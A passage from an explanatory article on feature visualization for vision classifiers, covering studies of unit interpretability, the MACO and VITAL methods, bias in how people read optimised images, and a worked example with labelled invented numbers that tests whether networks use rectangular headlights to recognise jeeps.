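*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic pictures for every network, including newer ones such as vision transformers and CLIP models. Synthetic pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary one. Textures optimised on an adversarially trained network would explain that network, not the one that missed the jeep, even if they were more helpful.

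These studies concern units inside a network, whose meaning people have to guess, whereas someone who optimises a texture chooses the class in advance. The results still suggest that an easy first step, before optimising a texture, is to look at the photographs of jeeps to which the classifier gives the highest and lowest margins.

### More natural pictures

Recent methods produce much clearer pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave that makes up the picture at the level found in natural images and adjusts only where its peaks lie. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture to give its activations the same distribution as those caused by real photographs, such as training pictures of the class, rather than to maximise the response.

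VITAL compares distributions by sorting their values and pairing them by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 at three places in the synthetic picture, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 in a photograph. The targets for the synthetic picture are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average squared difference is about 0.037. Because places do not have to match, the method can put a wheel anywhere, but it discourages fifty wheels because they would produce too many high values.

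Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures on the network they came from and on CLIP, which was not used to make them. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model assigned to the right class. "Waves only" is an earlier version of the method that Zhu and Cangelosi use.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 pictures, judged by ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 pictures, judged by CLIP | ViT-L/16 pictures, judged by CLIP |
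|---|---|---|---|
| Waves only | 21.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | | 69.1 | 64.8 |

The two older methods do badly in the first column, which is surprising because they explicitly try to raise the class logit. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features in the pictures mislead the network. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures were also the easiest for participants to describe in their own words.

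VITAL's weak point is its use of photographs as a guide. If most photographs of jeeps show mud, a picture with matching activations may show mud too, whether or not the classifier needs it to recognise a jeep. For units inside the network, VITAL reduces this problem by weighting activations with relevance scores from LRP. The tests in the table show that the pictures look like their class, but they do not show which features the classifier relies on. VITAL would also have an advantage in the layer-by-layer check of Geirhos and colleagues, because it optimises something very similar to what the check measures.

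An experimenter could add VITAL's comparison to a texture search, so that a painted jeep has to cause roughly the same activations as photographs of jeeps. The paint would probably look more natural, but the experimenter would still need a separate test to find out whether a headlight in it matters to the classifier.

### Seeing what one expects

Pestana and colleagues knew they were looking at a jeep when they saw headlights and grilles in its texture, and such knowledge can matter a lot. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can often work out which label a network gives to a strange picture. In one experiment, people actively rejected the network's label for only 3 of 48 pictures. A later paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement depended on which pictures and answer options the experimenters chose. Agreement dropped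 to near chance when these factors were controlled. People had apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

If the only choices are "jeep" and "goldfish", a dark grid between two pale spots is enough for a reader to pick "jeep". Görgün and colleagues recognised this problem in their own study, where rating how well a picture fits a given word was the easiest task but also the most biased, because the word gave away what the picture should show. They therefore had people describe some pictures without any hint. A reader of optimised textures should also describe them without a hint.

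### Testing the rectangular headlights

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter wants to know whether ImageNet classifiers recognise jeeps partly by their rectangular headlights, as the optimised texture suggests.

The experimenter first tests whether the rectangles reappear, by optimising textures for five jeep meshes with round lights on four networks. Each combination of mesh and network is run from five random starting points, giving 100 textures. The networks should include a vision transformer and a second training run of one of the others. As a control, the experimenter optimises another 100 textures on the same meshes for the class "minivan".

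People who know neither the target class nor the hypothesis then see close-ups of the front ends in mixed order and describe the lights. They report rectangular lights on 62 of the jeep textures and 35 of the minivan textures. For the jeep textures, the count is 19 of 20 on the original mesh and 14, 12, 10 and 7 on the other four. So the rectangles recur across runs, but they depend heavily on the mesh, and many appear even when the target class is minivan.

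Next, the experimenter has to describe the feature precisely enough for someone else to paint it without seeing the texture. "Jeep-like front" would be too vague. "Two pale upright rectangles with dark rims, in place of the round lights" will do. The experimenter then paints this feature alone on the original jeep and measures the average margin for one network in 200 scenes that the search did not use:

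| Surface of the jeep | Average margin | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with round lights | −1.2 | |
| Full optimised texture | 4.0 | +5.2 |
| Optimised texture, round lights put back | 3.7 | +4.9 |
| Original, rectangular lights painted on | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Original, round lights repainted in the same colours | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Original, random noise over the lights | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Random colours over the whole jeep | −2.0 | −0.8 |
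| Surface copied from photographs of a real jeep | 1.9 | +3.1 |

Painting rectangular lights helps a little, but so does the control, which repaints the round lights with the same pale centre and dark rim and helps almost as much. Without the control, the result would look like modest support for the hypothesis. The shape accounts for only 0.1 of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.2 if the scene-by-scene differences have a standard deviation of 0.7. The network responds mostly to the contrast of the lights.

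In the last row of the table, natural jeep paint achieves 3.1 of the 5.2 points gained, so features of ordinary jeeps could explain a good part of the effect. The other 2.1 points may come from patterns that real jeeps don't have, or from exaggerated versions of patterns they do have. The grille would be the obvious next candidate to test in the same way.

To test whether the network uses the shape of the lights in photographs, the experimenter takes 150 photographs of jeeps with rectangular lights and replaces these with round ones of similar size and brightness. The margin falls by 0.15 on average. Because editing can itself disturb a classifier, the experimenter also makes a second set of copies with different rectangular lights. The margin falls by 0.12 for these, so the change of shape accounts for only 0.03 of the original drop.

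A small loss could also mean that the lights are useful but the classifier can use the grille instead. The experimenter therefore repeats the comparison with the grille covered in every copy. If the round lights now lower the margin by 0.20 and the other rectangular lights by 0.14, the effect of shape has doubled to 0.06, but is still far smaller than the 5.2 points that the texture gained.

Given these numbers, the experimenter should drop the claim about rectangular headlights and report that contrast around the lights helps this network to recognise this jeep. The results would have supported the original claim if the rectangles had raised the margin by 2 points more than repainted round lights did, on most meshes and networks, and if removing them from photographs had lowered the margin by a point more than the control edit did.
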